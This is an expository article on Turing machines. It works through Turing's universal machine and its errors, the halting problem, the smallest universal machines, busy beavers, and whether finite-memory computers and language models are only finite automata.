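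With a second tape, the machine can copy the 0s there and then match them against the 1s in a single pass, so the number of steps grows only in proportion to the string's length. On one tape, the number of steps must grow faster than that. Hopcroft and Ullman show why with another pigeonhole argument, which uses *crossing sequences*. Pick a boundary between two neighbouring squares among the 0s, and list the states in which the head crosses it, in order. The head carries only its state across. If two boundaries had the same list, one could cut out the squares between them and join the ends. The head would cross the join in the same states as before, so the machine would still accept, although the string now had fewer 0s than 1s.

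Every boundary among the 0s therefore needs its own list, and there are few short ones. A machine with four states has 4 lists of length one, 16 of length two, and so on, so two million boundaries need lists with an average length of about ten. The average must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of n, which makes the total number of steps at least proportional to n log n. Crossing off every other symbol takes a number of steps proportional to n log n. The ten-rule machine takes far more, because it crosses the first boundary 3 times, the second 5 times and the two-millionth 4,000,001 times.

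The same limit holds for other tasks. Boston University (2026) teaches the theorem that a one-tape machine whose number of steps grows more slowly than n log n recognises only regular languages. Pighizzini credits the linear-time case to Hennie in 1965. A one-tape machine that makes only a fixed number of sweeps along its input, whatever the length, can do no more than a finite automaton, however much it writes, because it doesn't go back often enough to use what it has written.

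## Turing's universal machine

The ten-rule machine can only match 0s with 1s. Other tasks, such as adding numbers or checking parentheses, each need their own table. Turing showed in 1936 that a single table is enough for all of them. The machine with this table, which he called the *universal computing machine*, can *simulate* any other Turing machine. Given a description of the other machine on its tape, it carries out that machine's computation step by step in coded form.

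This is possible because a transition table has finitely many rules, so it can be written on a tape as a finite text. A clerk could follow any table without knowing its purpose, by repeatedly finding the rule for the present state and symbol and carrying it out. If Turing's analysis of the clerk is right, a Turing machine can do this too. But that analysis is not a mathematical proof, so Turing wrote out the table of a machine that follows any table written on its tape.

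For any machine M, Turing first imagined a second machine that writes out M's successive configurations instead of just M's digits. The second machine could have M's rules "written somewhere within itself" and consult them at each step. If one could swap those rules for another machine's, the result would be very close to a universal machine. Turing made the rules exchangeable by putting them on the tape.

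### A machine as a number

The universal machine has a fixed set of symbols, but the machines it simulates may have any number of states and symbols, so Turing needed a code that could name all of them with a few letters. He numbered the states q1, q2, q3 and so on, and the symbols S0 (the blank), S1 (the digit 0), S2 (the digit 1) and so on. He wrote a state as D followed by as many A's as its number, and a symbol as D followed by as many C's as its number. The letters L, R and N stand for a move left, a move right and no move.

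Each rule is a string of five items: the current state, the scanned symbol, the symbol to write, the move and the next state. Turing replaced the letters A, C, D, L, R and N and the semicolon with the digits 1 to 7, in that order, to turn the rules into a number. His first machine, which prints 0 1 0 1 without end, has four rules. Its states b, c, e and f become q1, q2, q3 and q4.

| Rule | Numbered | In letters | In digits |
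|---|---|---|---|
| δ(b, blank) = (c, 0, R) | q1 S0 S1 R q2 | DADDCRDAA; | 3133253117 |
| δ(c, blank) = (e, blank, R) | q2 S0 S0 R q3 | DAADDRDAAA; | 31133531117 |
| δ(e, blank) = (f, 1, R) | q3 S0 S2 R q4 | DAAADDCCRDAAAA; | 311133225311117 |
| δ(f, blank) = (b, blank, R) | q4 S0 S0 R q1 | DAAAADDRDA; | 31111335317 |

Together, the digits make 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317, which Turing called a *description number* of the machine. The code needs no spaces because every state and every symbol begins with a D. The string DADDCRDAA can only split into DA, D, DC, R and DAA, which means "in q1, on a blank, write 0, move right, go into q2". Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, compares the conversion to compiling, which translates a program that people can read into code that a computer can execute.

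A machine has more than one description number. Turing got a second number for the same sequence by adding a rule for state q1 scanning a 0, which never happens. This put 31323253117 at the end of the original number. Putting the rules in a different order also changes the number. But no number describes two different machines, so there are no more computable numbers than whole numbers. Georg Cantor had proved in the nineteenth century that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, so most real numbers are not computable.

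The same code works for a machine of any size. It writes the millionth state as a D followed by a million A's. The universal machine compares two such names one letter at a time, marking each letter it has compared, as Turing's reader ticks off the digits of a long theorem number.

### One full cycle

The universal machine's tape starts with the description of M, followed by a double colon, which counts as a single symbol, and then M's successive configurations, separated by colons. To write a configuration in code, the universal machine lists the symbols on M's tape from left to right and puts M's state just before the scanned symbol. These letters are on every second square, and the machine never erases them. It uses the squares in between for temporary marks, the letters u to z, each of which marks the letter on its left.

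After two steps, the 0101 machine has printed a 0 and left a gap, and it is in state q3 over a blank square. In code this configuration is DC D DAAA D. Without the marks, and with some corrections by later readers, the universal machine's tape now holds the four rules and the double colon:

;DADDCRDAA;DAADDRDAAA;DAAADDCCRDAAAA;DAAAADDRDA::

and to the right of them the history so far:

:DAD:0:DCDAAD:DCDDAAAD

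The 0 between colons is the digit M printed in its first step. The universal machine writes this digit separately so that the result is easy to read. The next cycle goes as follows.

1. **Mark the present state and symbol.** The machine goes to the last configuration and marks the letters DAAAD, which stand for state q3 and a blank, with y's.
2. **Search the rules.** It starts with the last rule in the list. It marks that rule's semicolon with a z, to show that it has tried the rule, and marks the rule's first two items, DAAAAD, with x's. Then it compares the letters marked x with those marked y. The first four agree, but the fifth is an A in the rule and a D in the configuration. The machine clears the x's and y's, marks the configuration's state and symbol again, and goes on to the next semicolon to the left that has no z. The rule there begins DAAAD, so it matches.
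3. **Mark the operations.** In the matching rule, the machine marks the symbol to write and the move, DCCR, with u's. It marks the next state, DAAAA, with y's, and erases the z's.
4. **Mark the old configuration.** The symbol just before the state gets an x, and everything further left gets v's. Anything to the right of the scanned symbol would get w's, but here there is nothing. The old state and scanned symbol get no marks, because the rule replaces them. The machine then writes a colon at the end of the tape.
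5. **Print any digit.** The rule puts a 1 on a blank square, so the machine writes a 1 and another colon.
6. **Write out the next configuration.** The machine copies the marked pieces to the end of the tape. For a move to the right, the order is v, x, u, y, w.
7. **Clear the marks** and begin again with the new configuration.

Step 6 puts together the following pieces:

| Mark | Copied from | Letters | Meaning |
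|---|---|---|---|
| v | old configuration | DC | 0 on the first square |
| x | old configuration | D | blank on the second square |
| u | rule | DCC | 1 on the third square |
| y | rule | DAAAA | state q4 |
| w | old configuration | none | nothing further right |

M has reached a square it had not visited before, so the universal machine adds a D for the blank there. The result is DCDDCCDAAAAD, which stands for 0, blank, 1, q4, blank. This is the configuration the 0101 machine reaches in its third step.

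The position of the state in the string shows where M's head is, so moving the head changes the order of the pieces. For a move to the left, the order is v, y, x, u, w, which puts the state in front of the symbol that used to be on its left. If the head stays still, the order is v, x, y, u, w.

The whole cycle consists of finding, comparing, copying and erasing marked letters. Turing wrote a small table for each of these jobs, with gaps for the symbols involved and the next state, and built the universal table from them. Programmers now call such parts subroutines, and Copeland describes the 1936 paper as in effect the first programming manual of the computer age. To copy a letter, the machine reads it, enters one of three states depending on whether it is an A, a C or a D, then moves to the end of the written part of the tape and writes it there. Its state never has to record more than one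 letter of M's configuration, and the rest stays on the tape.

Turing's machine always starts M on a blank tape. To give M an input, one can write it in the same code into the first configuration.

### Errors in Turing's table

The universal table does not work as Turing printed it, but his 1937 correction dealt with other parts of the paper. It addressed formal errors in the Entscheidungsproblem proof, which the logician Paul Bernays had pointed out, and a difficulty in how sequences of digits represent real numbers.

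Emil Post checked the construction in detail and published one major correction and a list of minor ones in *Recursive Unsolvability of a Problem of Thue* (1947). Turing's machine wrote M's first configuration as DA, which gives the state but no scanned symbol, so it had no complete configuration to match against M's instructions. The same thing happened whenever M moved right onto a fresh square, as the 0101 machine does at every step. Post added a line to the table that writes the missing D, which stands for a blank. One of his minor corrections was to begin the description with a semicolon instead of ending with one, which moves the last 7 of the description number to the front.

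Donald Davies also found the missing blank, along with an error that is not on Post's list. In 1947 he was working at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, on the small team building a computer to Turing's design. After a failed comparison, the machine erases the y's that mark the configuration, and Turing's table then sends it straight on to the next rule. With no marked configuration to compare that rule with, the machine fails every later comparison too. Davies corrected this by sending the machine back one stage further, so that it marks the configuration again.

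When Davies told Turing about the errors, Turing grew impatient and made it clear that Davies was wasting both their time. Nearly fifty years later, Davies simulated his own simpler redesign of the universal machine, because the original was too slow and had too many states, and it worked. He conceded that only a simulation built directly from Turing's tables would settle whether any errors remain. Copeland's collection includes his corrections and his account of them. Each known error can be fixed in a line or two, and none casts doubt on whether a universal machine exists.

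### The cost of simulation

Turing's universal machine writes out M's entire configuration for each step and keeps all the old ones. After 1,000 steps, the 0101 machine has used 1,000 squares. Its last configuration takes 1,753 letters in code, and all its configurations together take about 880,000. Each letter has a square for marks beside it, so the universal machine's tape is about 1.76 million squares long.

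Moving along the tape takes even more steps. To copy one letter, the machine goes back to the beginning of the tape, searches from there for the mark, and then travels to the far end to write. If M takes t steps and keeps moving onto new squares, each configuration grows in proportion to t, the tape in proportion to t², and the total number of steps in proportion to t⁴. The universal machine takes trillions of steps to simulate a thousand steps of the 0101 machine. Davies called the design extremely slow, but added that Turing would have thought this irrelevant to his purpose. It was irrelevant, because a function is computable however many steps it takes.

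A universal machine can avoid this waste by keeping a single copy of M's tape, changing it in place, and carrying M's state and rules along beside the simulated head. Simulating each step of M then takes a number of steps that depends on the size of M's table but not on how long M has been running.

A machine with several tapes is harder to simulate because its heads may be far apart. If the universal machine has to sweep across everything they have written at each step, simulating t steps takes time proportional to t². Fred Hennie and Richard Stearns proved in 1966 that a universal machine with two tapes can simulate t steps in time proportional to t log t, however many tapes M has. Their machine keeps all the scanned squares in one place and shifts the contents of the tapes past it. It divides the contents into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 squares and so on, and leaves some room in each so that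 it rarely has to move the large blocks. A block of 1,024 squares takes about 1,000 times as long to move as a single square, but the machine moves it about 1,000 times less often. Each size of block therefore takes about the same time per step on average, and the number of sizes grows like the logarithm of t, reaching about twenty for a million steps.

### The program on the tape

Copeland and Proudfoot's *Alan Turing* describes how users of the first large electronic computers, the British Colossus and the American ENIAC, had to re-route cables by hand and set switches for each new task. The universal machine needs no rewiring, because its instructions are on the tape with everything else. Turing explained in a 1947 lecture that all the complexity of the imitated machine goes onto the tape, so the universal machine itself stays as simple as before. Computers that work this way are called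 *stored-program* computers.

Once a program is stored as text in memory, other programs can read, copy and change it. One proof in Turing's 1936 paper uses a machine that writes programs. Given the description of a machine M, it writes the description of a second machine, which does the same as M except that it prints a different mark in place of M's first 0. It then writes the description of a third machine, which replaces M's first two 0s, and so on. A universal machine is itself a Turing machine with its own description, so it can simulate itself simulating another machine. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* compares this to running one computer as a program on another.

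Turing's 1936 paper proved that one machine with stored programs is enough for every computation, but historians disagree about how directly the first stored-program computers came from it. By 1944, Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who led the ENIAC project, had thought of keeping instructions and data in one memory. Electronic circuits would have stood idle while a punched-card reader fed them one instruction after another, so the instructions had to be in a memory as fast as the circuits. According to Copeland, this was still far from Turing's idea of a universal machine. John von Neumann, who joined the project in 1944, knew Turing's paper and later gave it to his own engineers to read. On 21 June 1948, a small machine at Manchester University became the first electronic stored-program computer to run a program.

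### The halting problem

In modern versions, the universal machine halts if the machine it simulates halts, and otherwise runs for ever. Running it can therefore confirm that a machine halts but never that it doesn't, because a machine still running after a million steps might halt on the next one. No Turing machine solves the halting problem for every machine and input.

Turing asked whether a machine would go on printing digits forever, not whether it would halt, since his machines were supposed to run forever. Petzold (2007), in *Turing and the Halting Problem*, credits the version with halting machines to Stephen Kleene, who taught it from 1941 and published it in 1952. The name "halting problem" probably comes from lectures that the logician Martin Davis gave from 1952, and it reached a wider public in his 1958 book.

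The usual proof assumes that a machine H solves the halting problem, and derives a contradiction. Given the description of any machine and any input, H always stops with the right answer, yes or no. One can then build another machine, G, that uses H as a part. Given a machine's description, G copies it and runs H to find out whether the machine halts when its input is its own description. G moves right forever if H answers yes, and halts if H answers no.

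The 0101 machine, for example, has no rule for a semicolon, so it halts when run on its own description, and G would run forever when given that description. A machine that moves right whatever it reads never halts, so G would halt when given that machine's description.

G has a finite table, so it has a description that can be given to G as input. If H answers that G halts on this input, G runs forever. If H answers that G runs forever, G halts. H is wrong in both cases, so no such machine as H can exist.

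This is a *diagonal argument*, a method that goes back to Cantor. In a grid with a row for each machine and a column for each description, each cell can record whether that row's machine halts on that column's description. The diagonal cells record whether each machine halts on its own description. G does the opposite, so it differs from every row in at least one cell. But the grid has a row for every machine, so G cannot exist.

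Turing knew of a proof like this, in which a machine reverses the digits on the diagonal, but he worried that it might leave readers with a feeling that "there must be something wrong", so he gave one without the reversal. He supposed that some machine could tell which description numbers belong to machines that print digits for ever, and combined it with the universal machine. The combined machine goes through the whole numbers in order. When it finds the first such description number, it simulates that machine and prints the first digit of its output. For the second, it prints the second digit of that machine's output, and so on. Every stage ends after finitely many steps, so the combined machine itself prints digits for ever, and its own number is among those it finds. When it reaches that number, it has to work out its next digit by simulating itself, and the simulation reaches the same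 point and has to start another. It never finishes, which contradicts the conclusion that it prints digits for ever.

Davis's book states a theorem that there is a single machine whose halting problem is unsolvable. The universal machine is an example. A method for telling on which tapes the universal machine halts would also tell whether any other machine halts, since one could put that machine's description on the tape.

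The proof shows that no single method can decide for every machine whether it halts, but we can still answer the question for some machines. The ten-rule machine halts on every string, for example, and the 0101 machine never halts when started on a blank tape. Turing noted that one can often prove such results for whole classes of machines. The proof also depends on the tape being unlimited. If memory is fixed, the halting problem is solvable in principle.

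Post found the same kind of difficulty in a convention of Turing's, which let machines erase symbols only on every second square and imposed some similar restrictions. Whether a machine obeys the convention depends on everything it does while running, so no machine can identify all the tables that obey it. Post thought Turing had made the convention part of his definition of a machine, and that it had spoiled the theory. In a draft letter to Church, Turing answered that he had meant it only as a convenience for describing particular machines. The usual modern definitions leave it out.

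To settle the Entscheidungsproblem, Turing first showed that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether that machine will ever print a 0. He then gave a method of writing, for any machine, a formula of first-order logic that is provable exactly if the machine ever prints a 0. A procedure for determining which formulas are provable could therefore be used to determine which machines ever print a 0. If the Church–Turing thesis is true, no such procedure exists.

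## The smallest universal machines

Turing built his universal table from general-purpose parts and did not try to make it short. In 1956 Claude Shannon asked how small such a table could be, and computer scientists have competed to find the smallest ever since. They measure a machine's size by its number of states and symbols. The shortest tables they have found for a universal machine with an ordinary tape have 22 rules, about twice as many as the machine that matches 0s with 1s.

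### Trading states for symbols

In *A universal Turing machine with two internal states* (1956), Shannon showed how to cut either the number of states or the number of symbols to two by letting the other grow. To cut the symbols, the new machine represents each old symbol as a block of 0s and 1s. Five symbols need blocks of three digits, and the machine uses extra states to store the digits of the block it is reading. According to Wolfram Science's *History [of universal Turing machines]*, this method turns a machine with 7 states and 4 symbols into one with 43 states and 2 symbols.

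Cutting the number of states to two is harder, because two states are too few to record which state the old machine would be in. Shannon stored that information on the tape, by attaching to the symbol under the head a number that identifies the old machine's state. When the old machine would move to the next square, the new machine transfers the number there one unit at a time.

Suppose the old machine, in state 2 on a 0, writes a 1, moves right onto another 0 and goes into state 3. The new machine starts on a square holding "0 with a 2" and takes seven steps:

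| Step | Old square afterwards | New square afterwards | Head moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 with a 3 | 0 | right |
| 2 | 1 with a 3 | 0 with a 1 | left |
| 3 | 1 with a 2 | 0 with a 1 | right |
| 4 | 1 with a 2 | 0 with a 2 | left |
| 5 | 1 with a 1 | 0 with a 2 | right |
| 6 | 1 with a 1 | 0 with a 3 | left |
| 7 | 1 | 0 with a 3 | right |

On a fresh square, the two states record which side the head came from. After that, they record whether the transfer is still going on. Each numbered symbol also needs one mark for whether its square is giving or receiving, and another for which side the other square is on. An old machine with m symbols and n states can therefore be turned into a two-state machine with at most 4mn + m symbols. For the ten-rule machine, which has five symbols and four states, the limit is 85 symbols.

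A universal Turing machine needs more than one state, however many symbols it has. The head of a one-state machine carries no information from one square to the next beyond the fact that it has arrived. Shannon gave a proof, but Neary and Woods (2011) report in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* that it relied on too strict a definition of universality. Hermann proved the general case in 1968.

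### Tag systems and Minsky's machine

In the early 1960s Marvin Minsky and Shigeru Watanabe had a running competition to find the smallest universal machine. Minsky's 1962 entry had 7 states and 4 symbols. It was so small because it simulated *tag systems*, which Emil Post had invented in the 1920s, instead of simulating Turing machines directly.

A 2-tag system consists of a word and a fixed list of rules, one for each letter. At each step one looks at the first letter of the word, adds the string its rule gives to the end, and deletes the first two letters. Liesbeth De Mol found a striking example with three rules: a gives bc, b gives a, and c gives aaa. From aaa it runs like this:

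aaa → abc → cbc → caaa → aaaaa

Three a's have become five. Starting with four a's gives aaaa → aabc → bcbc → bca → aa, so four become two. The system halves an even number and turns an odd number n into (3n + 1)/2. It has no head and no state, so only alignment distinguishes odd from even. It removes the a's in pairs, and a leftover a shifts the reading by one letter, so the system reads the c's and skips the b's.

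John Cocke and Minsky proved that 2-tag systems can simulate every Turing machine. They treated the tape on each side of the head as a number and wrote each number as a row of identical letters. Moving the head one square halves one number and doubles the other. As the example shows, a tag system can halve a row and detect any remainder.

Minsky's machine keeps the rules of the tag system on the left part of its tape and the word on the right. It codes each letter as a row of strokes, with as many strokes as there are separating marks between the word and that letter's rule. To find the rule, the machine crosses off one stroke and one separating mark at a time until the strokes run out. It then deletes the first two letters, copies the rule's string to the end of the word, restores the marks and starts again. Because a letter's code gives the distance to its rule, the machine doesn't have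 to compare names to find the rule, as Turing's universal machine did.

### The records

Most of the later records came from this technique. Margenstern (2010) recounts that Yurii Rogozhin found seven small universal machines in 1982 and that the list did not change for ten years. Rogozhin then improved two of them, and in 1996 he published the list in the left-hand column below. Neary and Woods found four of the current record holders, which simulate *bi-tag systems*. These systems usually read and delete one letter at a time, but some of their rules read and delete two.

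| Rogozhin's list (1996) | Smallest now | Rules now | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 states, 2 symbols | 15 states, 2 symbols | at most 29 | Neary and Woods |
| 10 states, 3 symbols | 9 states, 3 symbols | at most 26 | Neary and Woods |
| 7 states, 4 symbols | 6 states, 4 symbols | at most 23 | Neary and Woods |
| 5 states, 5 symbols | 5 states, 5 symbols | 22 | Neary and Woods |
| 4 states, 6 symbols | 4 states, 6 symbols | 22 | Rogozhin |
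| 3 states, 10 symbols | 3 states, 9 symbols | at most 26 | Kudlek and Rogozhin |
| 2 states, 18 symbols | 2 states, 18 symbols | at most 35 | Rogozhin |

The "at most" figures leave one cell of the table empty so that the machine can halt. *On Small Universal Reversible Turing Machines* (Yokoyama, October 2026) lists the same seven sizes.

The complexity has moved from the rule table to two other places, one of which is the text on the tape. Before the 7-state machine can run a program, somebody has to translate the program into tag rules and the tag rules into strokes and marks. Yokoyama mentions that the standard book on small reversible machines does not write out its encodings because the descriptions would be lengthy.

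The other is running time. Cocke and Minsky's rows of letters are tally marks, so a stretch of tape only twenty squares long can need a row of over a million letters. For decades the smallest universal machines therefore seemed to be exponentially slow, and a short table seemed to make this unavoidable. Then Woods and Neary proved, in *On the time complexity of 2-tag systems and small universal Turing machines* (2006), that a tag system can work without the tallies. They found a quick way to pick out one letter by its position among the others, which had been the difficulty.

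With later improvements, the machines that use 2-tag systems can simulate t steps of a Turing machine in time proportional to t⁴(log t)². The bound is t⁶ for the four Neary and Woods machines in the table, and t² for somewhat larger machines that simulate Turing machines directly. Doubling the length of the simulated computation multiplies the t² bound by 4 and the t⁶ bound by 64. Nobody has proved that small machines have to be slower than larger ones.

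### Rule 110

Tables can shrink further if the tape does not start out blank. A *weakly universal* machine may start with a fixed word repeated endlessly on either side of its input. A universal machine normally uses part of its table to restore the program after marking it. If the tape holds fresh copies of the program at regular intervals, the machine can move on to the next copy instead.

The smallest weakly universal machines have 2 states and 4 symbols, 3 states and 3 symbols, or 6 states and 2 symbols. Neary and Woods made them so small by having them simulate Rule 110, a *cellular automaton*. This is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once. A 0 takes the value of its right-hand neighbour. A 1 stays 1 unless both its neighbours are 1, and then it becomes 0. From a single 1, the row develops like this:

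00001 → 00011 → 00111 → 01101 → 11111

There are eight possible neighbourhoods, from 111 down to 000. Their results, read in order, are 01101110, which is 110 in binary.

Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal and published the full proof in 2004. The proof uses *cyclic tag systems* as an intermediate step. These systems operate on words made only of the letters Y and N. Their rules are a list of strings, which the system cycles through, one per step. At each step, the system deletes the first letter of the word and, if that letter was Y, adds the current string to the end.

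Cyclic tag systems can imitate 2-tag systems. For De Mol's example, let a be YNN, b be NYN and c be NNY. The list holds the codes for bc, a and aaa, followed by three empty strings. In the first three steps, the system deletes the first letter's code, and the single Y in that code makes it append the entry for that letter. In the next three steps, it deletes the second letter's code and appends nothing. After six steps, aaa has become abc, which matches one step of the 2-tag system.

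In Rule 110, Cook used small patterns that travel through a regular background at constant speeds and change when they collide. A group of patterns that stay in place represents the word. The list of strings arrives repeatedly from the right and meets the word one letter at a time. If the letter is Y, the next string passes through to the far end of the word, and if it is N, a collision destroys the string. A regular stream of patterns from the left fixes the new letters in place.

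The stream and the list have to continue for ever, so Cook's row starts with one fixed word repeated endlessly to the left and another to the right. As with a Turing machine's tape, one can add copies of these words as needed, because an effect spreads by at most one cell per step. Cook's chain of simulations included the exponentially slow tag systems, and Neary and Woods reduced the time to a polynomial here too. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (Noronha, 2026) builds Rule 110 from three simpler rules that alternate along the row, none of which distinguishes left from right.

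A machine that Hans Kleine Büning and Thomas Ottmann designed in the 1970s shows most clearly how far a prepared tape can replace a table of rules. It has 2 states and 3 symbols, works on a two-dimensional sheet and never writes anything. On an ordinary tape, a machine that can't write does no more than a finite automaton. Repeated blocks cover the sheet, and each contains the whole program. The program uses two counters, which is enough for any computation, and the machine stores their values as its position, counted in blocks across and up from the corner of the sheet. This method causes a doubly exponential slowdown.

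### Smith's tape

In May 2007 Stephen Wolfram, whose book *A New Kind of Science* had first described Cook's result, offered $25,000 for a proof or disproof that a certain machine with 2 states and 3 symbols was universal. It has six rules:

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, R, B | 2, L, A | 1, L, A |
| B | 2, L, A | 2, R, B | 0, R, A |

That October, Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* declared the machine universal and named Alex Smith, a 20-year-old student from Birmingham, the winner.

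Smith had shown that the six rules can run any cyclic tag system for any chosen number of steps, given a suitably prepared finite stretch of tape. But a universal machine must run computations whose length isn't known in advance. Smith therefore joined infinitely many prepared stretches into one starting tape, each making the machine run the system for more steps than the one before. This tape is endless but not periodic, and critics asked whether the universality came from the tape rather than the machine.

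On a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, Pratt (2007), in *2,3 Turing machine proof controversy*, asked whether such a tape could make a non-universal machine universal. He used the example of the *linear bounded automaton*, a Turing machine that may use only the squares its input occupies. It is not universal, because a long enough computation won't fit. But if one could give it longer and longer prepared inputs, one after another, any computation that halts would eventually fit, so by that standard it would be universal too.

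Smith replied that a linear bounded automaton can't take an infinite input. Someone would have to restart it by hand on each new finite input, and a definition of universality should not allow that. His own machine moves from one stretch of tape to the next by itself. Pratt answered that small changes to the definition can matter a great deal. For example, no machine with a single counter is universal, but a starting tape that supplies a second counter can make one universal.

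Extending a blank tape requires no memory. Extending Cook's row requires remembering a place in a fixed word, which a finite automaton can do. But a finite automaton working by itself can only produce a sequence that eventually repeats, so it could not produce Smith's tape, which takes a growing memory to extend. Smith was right that whatever extends the tape need not be a universal computer, and the six rules do carry out the computation. But because part of the growing memory is outside the machine and its tape, Smith's result is weaker than universality in Turing's sense, and weaker than Cook's.

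### Sizes that are too small

The halting problem of a universal machine is unsolvable, so a size is ruled out if some method decides, for every machine of that size and every input, whether the machine halts. Neary and Woods list the sizes ruled out this way: machines with one symbol, machines with one state, and two-symbol machines with two or three states. Liudmila Pavlotskaya also claimed the same for machines with two states and three symbols but did not publish a proof. Her claim would not contradict Smith's result, because it concerns machines with a halting rule. Wolfram's machine has none, since all six cells of its table are in use, and so it never halts.

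It is not known whether any two-symbol machine with 4 to 14 states is universal. Manfred Kudlek classified the machines with two states and two symbols, which are too small to be universal, and found that they recognise only regular languages, except that one can do the matching task for which the ten-rule machine uses four states and five symbols.

The newest records concern *reversible* machines, in which each configuration has at most one possible predecessor, so one could run them backwards. Yokoyama's smallest three-state universal machine of this kind has 600 symbols, down from the previous record of 36,654. Another reversible universal machine has 85 states and 2 symbols, down from 138 states. Yokoyama proved that no reversible machine with two states is universal, however many symbols it has. In a two-state reversible machine, the state is just the direction of the last move, so the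 only information that can pass from one side of the tape to the other is that the head has come back. The proof checker Lean has verified these theorems.

### Busy beavers

A small table can also do a great deal without a program on its tape. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó proposed a competition, the *busy beaver* game, in which every machine with n states and two symbols starts on a tape of 0s. Some of these machines run forever, and S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any that halt. No machine can compute S(n) for every n, because that would solve the halting problem. An n-state machine that is still running after S(n) steps will never halt.

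The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps and leaves 4,098 1s on the tape:

| State | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, R, B | 1, L, C |
| B | 1, R, C | 1, R, B |
| C | 1, R, D | 0, L, E |
| D | 1, L, A | 1, L, D |
| E | 1, R, halt | 0, L, A |

These rules do arithmetic, though nobody designed them for a purpose. The machine builds a pattern whose length depends on a number x, then works through it to make the next pattern. It starts with x = 0. If x is divisible by 3, the next x is (5x + 18)/3, and if x leaves remainder 1, it is (5x + 22)/3. If x leaves remainder 2, the machine halts. The values of x are 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284, and the machine halts at 12,284 because it leaves remainder 2.

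Proving that no five-state machine runs longer and then halts requires showing that all the remaining machines never halt. Allen Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which an online collaboration that began in 2022 completed in 2024. There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state tables, but most are variants of one another or differ only in rules they never use, so the collaboration had to examine only 181,385,789.

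The collaborators wrote programs that decide whether families of machines halt. Most of these programs look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, contains no halting configuration, and can't be left by following the machine's rules. A machine with such a set never halts. The programs could not decide thirteen machines, which needed proofs of their own. One of them falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. The proof checker Coq verified the whole argument. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), contributors finished translating it into Lean in July 2026, most of it with the AI model Claude.

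The result covers only machines that start on an empty tape. A universal machine needs a program to read, so the result does not rule out one with five states.

With more states, a machine can search for the answer to a famous question. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 25-state machine that halts only if some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes, so anyone who knew S(25) could in principle settle Goldbach's conjecture by running the machine for that many steps. A post by theHigherGeometer (October 2026) pointed to a 230-state machine that halts if and only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict one another. If those axioms are consistent, they can't prove that the machine runs for ever, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

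The difficulty begins at six states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, 1,303 six-state machines were still undecided on 30 October 2026. One of the hard cases, Antihydra, in effect starts with 8 and keeps multiplying by 3/2, rounding down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It halts if the sequence so far ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. It almost certainly never halts, but nobody has proved this.

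Some six-state machines run for a very long time before halting. The 2022 record exceeded a tower of fifteen tens, in which each ten is the exponent of the one below. In June 2025 a contributor known as mxdys raised the height of the tower to over eleven million, then broke that record in the same month. The new machine has twelve cells in its table, and it runs for more steps than a tower of tens whose height is a second tower of tens, whose height is a third tower a little more than eight tens high.

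## A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory

A universal machine needs a tape that can always grow. A laptop has a fixed amount of memory, and so does every other computer anyone has built. Some people conclude that a real computer is only a finite automaton, and a few go on to conclude that it cannot reason. This *finitude argument* has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every physical device has finitely many states.
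2. A device with finitely many states is a finite automaton.
3. Reasoning needs more than a finite automaton.
4. Therefore no physical device reasons.

The conclusion follows if the words keep the same meaning throughout, but "state" is used in two senses. When people count a laptop's states, they include everything in its memory, so each of those states corresponds to a Turing machine's configuration rather than its state.

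### Who argues this way

On the internet newsgroup sci.math, Dubuque (1997), in *Turing Machines vs. Real-World Computers*, wrote that all computers one could then build were finite-state machines, another name for finite automata. Such a machine can add whole numbers of any length, Dubuque explained, but it cannot multiply them or even square them. (The automata in question write a digit of output at each step.)

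To add two numbers, the machine reads their digits in pairs from the right and remembers only the carry. Squaring is harder because the answer can be about twice as long as the input. In binary, for example, the square of a 1 followed by n 0s is a 1 followed by 2n 0s. Working from the right, the machine has written only about half of the answer when it reaches the end of its input. It still has to write about n more 0s and then a 1, and with no input left, only its state determines what it writes. If it has fewer than n states, it must return to an earlier state before it reaches the 1, so it writes 0s forever.

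A laptop can multiply two numbers of a billion digits each, which together with their product take up less than 2 of its 16 gigabytes. Dubuque's limitation applies to a laptop only when the numbers are too long for its memory, and Dubuque drew no conclusion about reasoning.

Language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, are "very large finite automata rather than Turing-complete systems", according to daily.dev's *Why Large Language Models Cannot Still Actually Reason*, a summary of an essay by the computer scientist Alejandro Piad Morffis. The summary gives two reasons why they cannot reason consistently: their fixed computational capacity and the randomness in their output. The blog post *Turing Incomplete AI* speculates that language models have often failed at logic because deduction proceeds in steps and therefore requires a Turing-complete design.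 It criticizes the models less for their size than for having to reread their text for every word they write, instead of keeping a memory from one word to the next.

### Counting the states

A gigabyte of memory is 2³⁰ bytes of eight bits each, so 16 gigabytes are 137,438,953,472 bits. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so the number of possible contents is 2 to the power of 137,438,953,472, or about 10 to the power of 41 billion. Printed at 3,000 digits a page, this number would fill nearly 14 million pages, while the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰, would fit on one line.

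It is hard to dispute that every device has finitely many states. A bigger drive increases the number but keeps it finite, and in 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived an upper limit on the information that a region of given size and energy can hold. But a device can have an enormous number of states without being large or complicated, because n bits are enough for 2ⁿ states.

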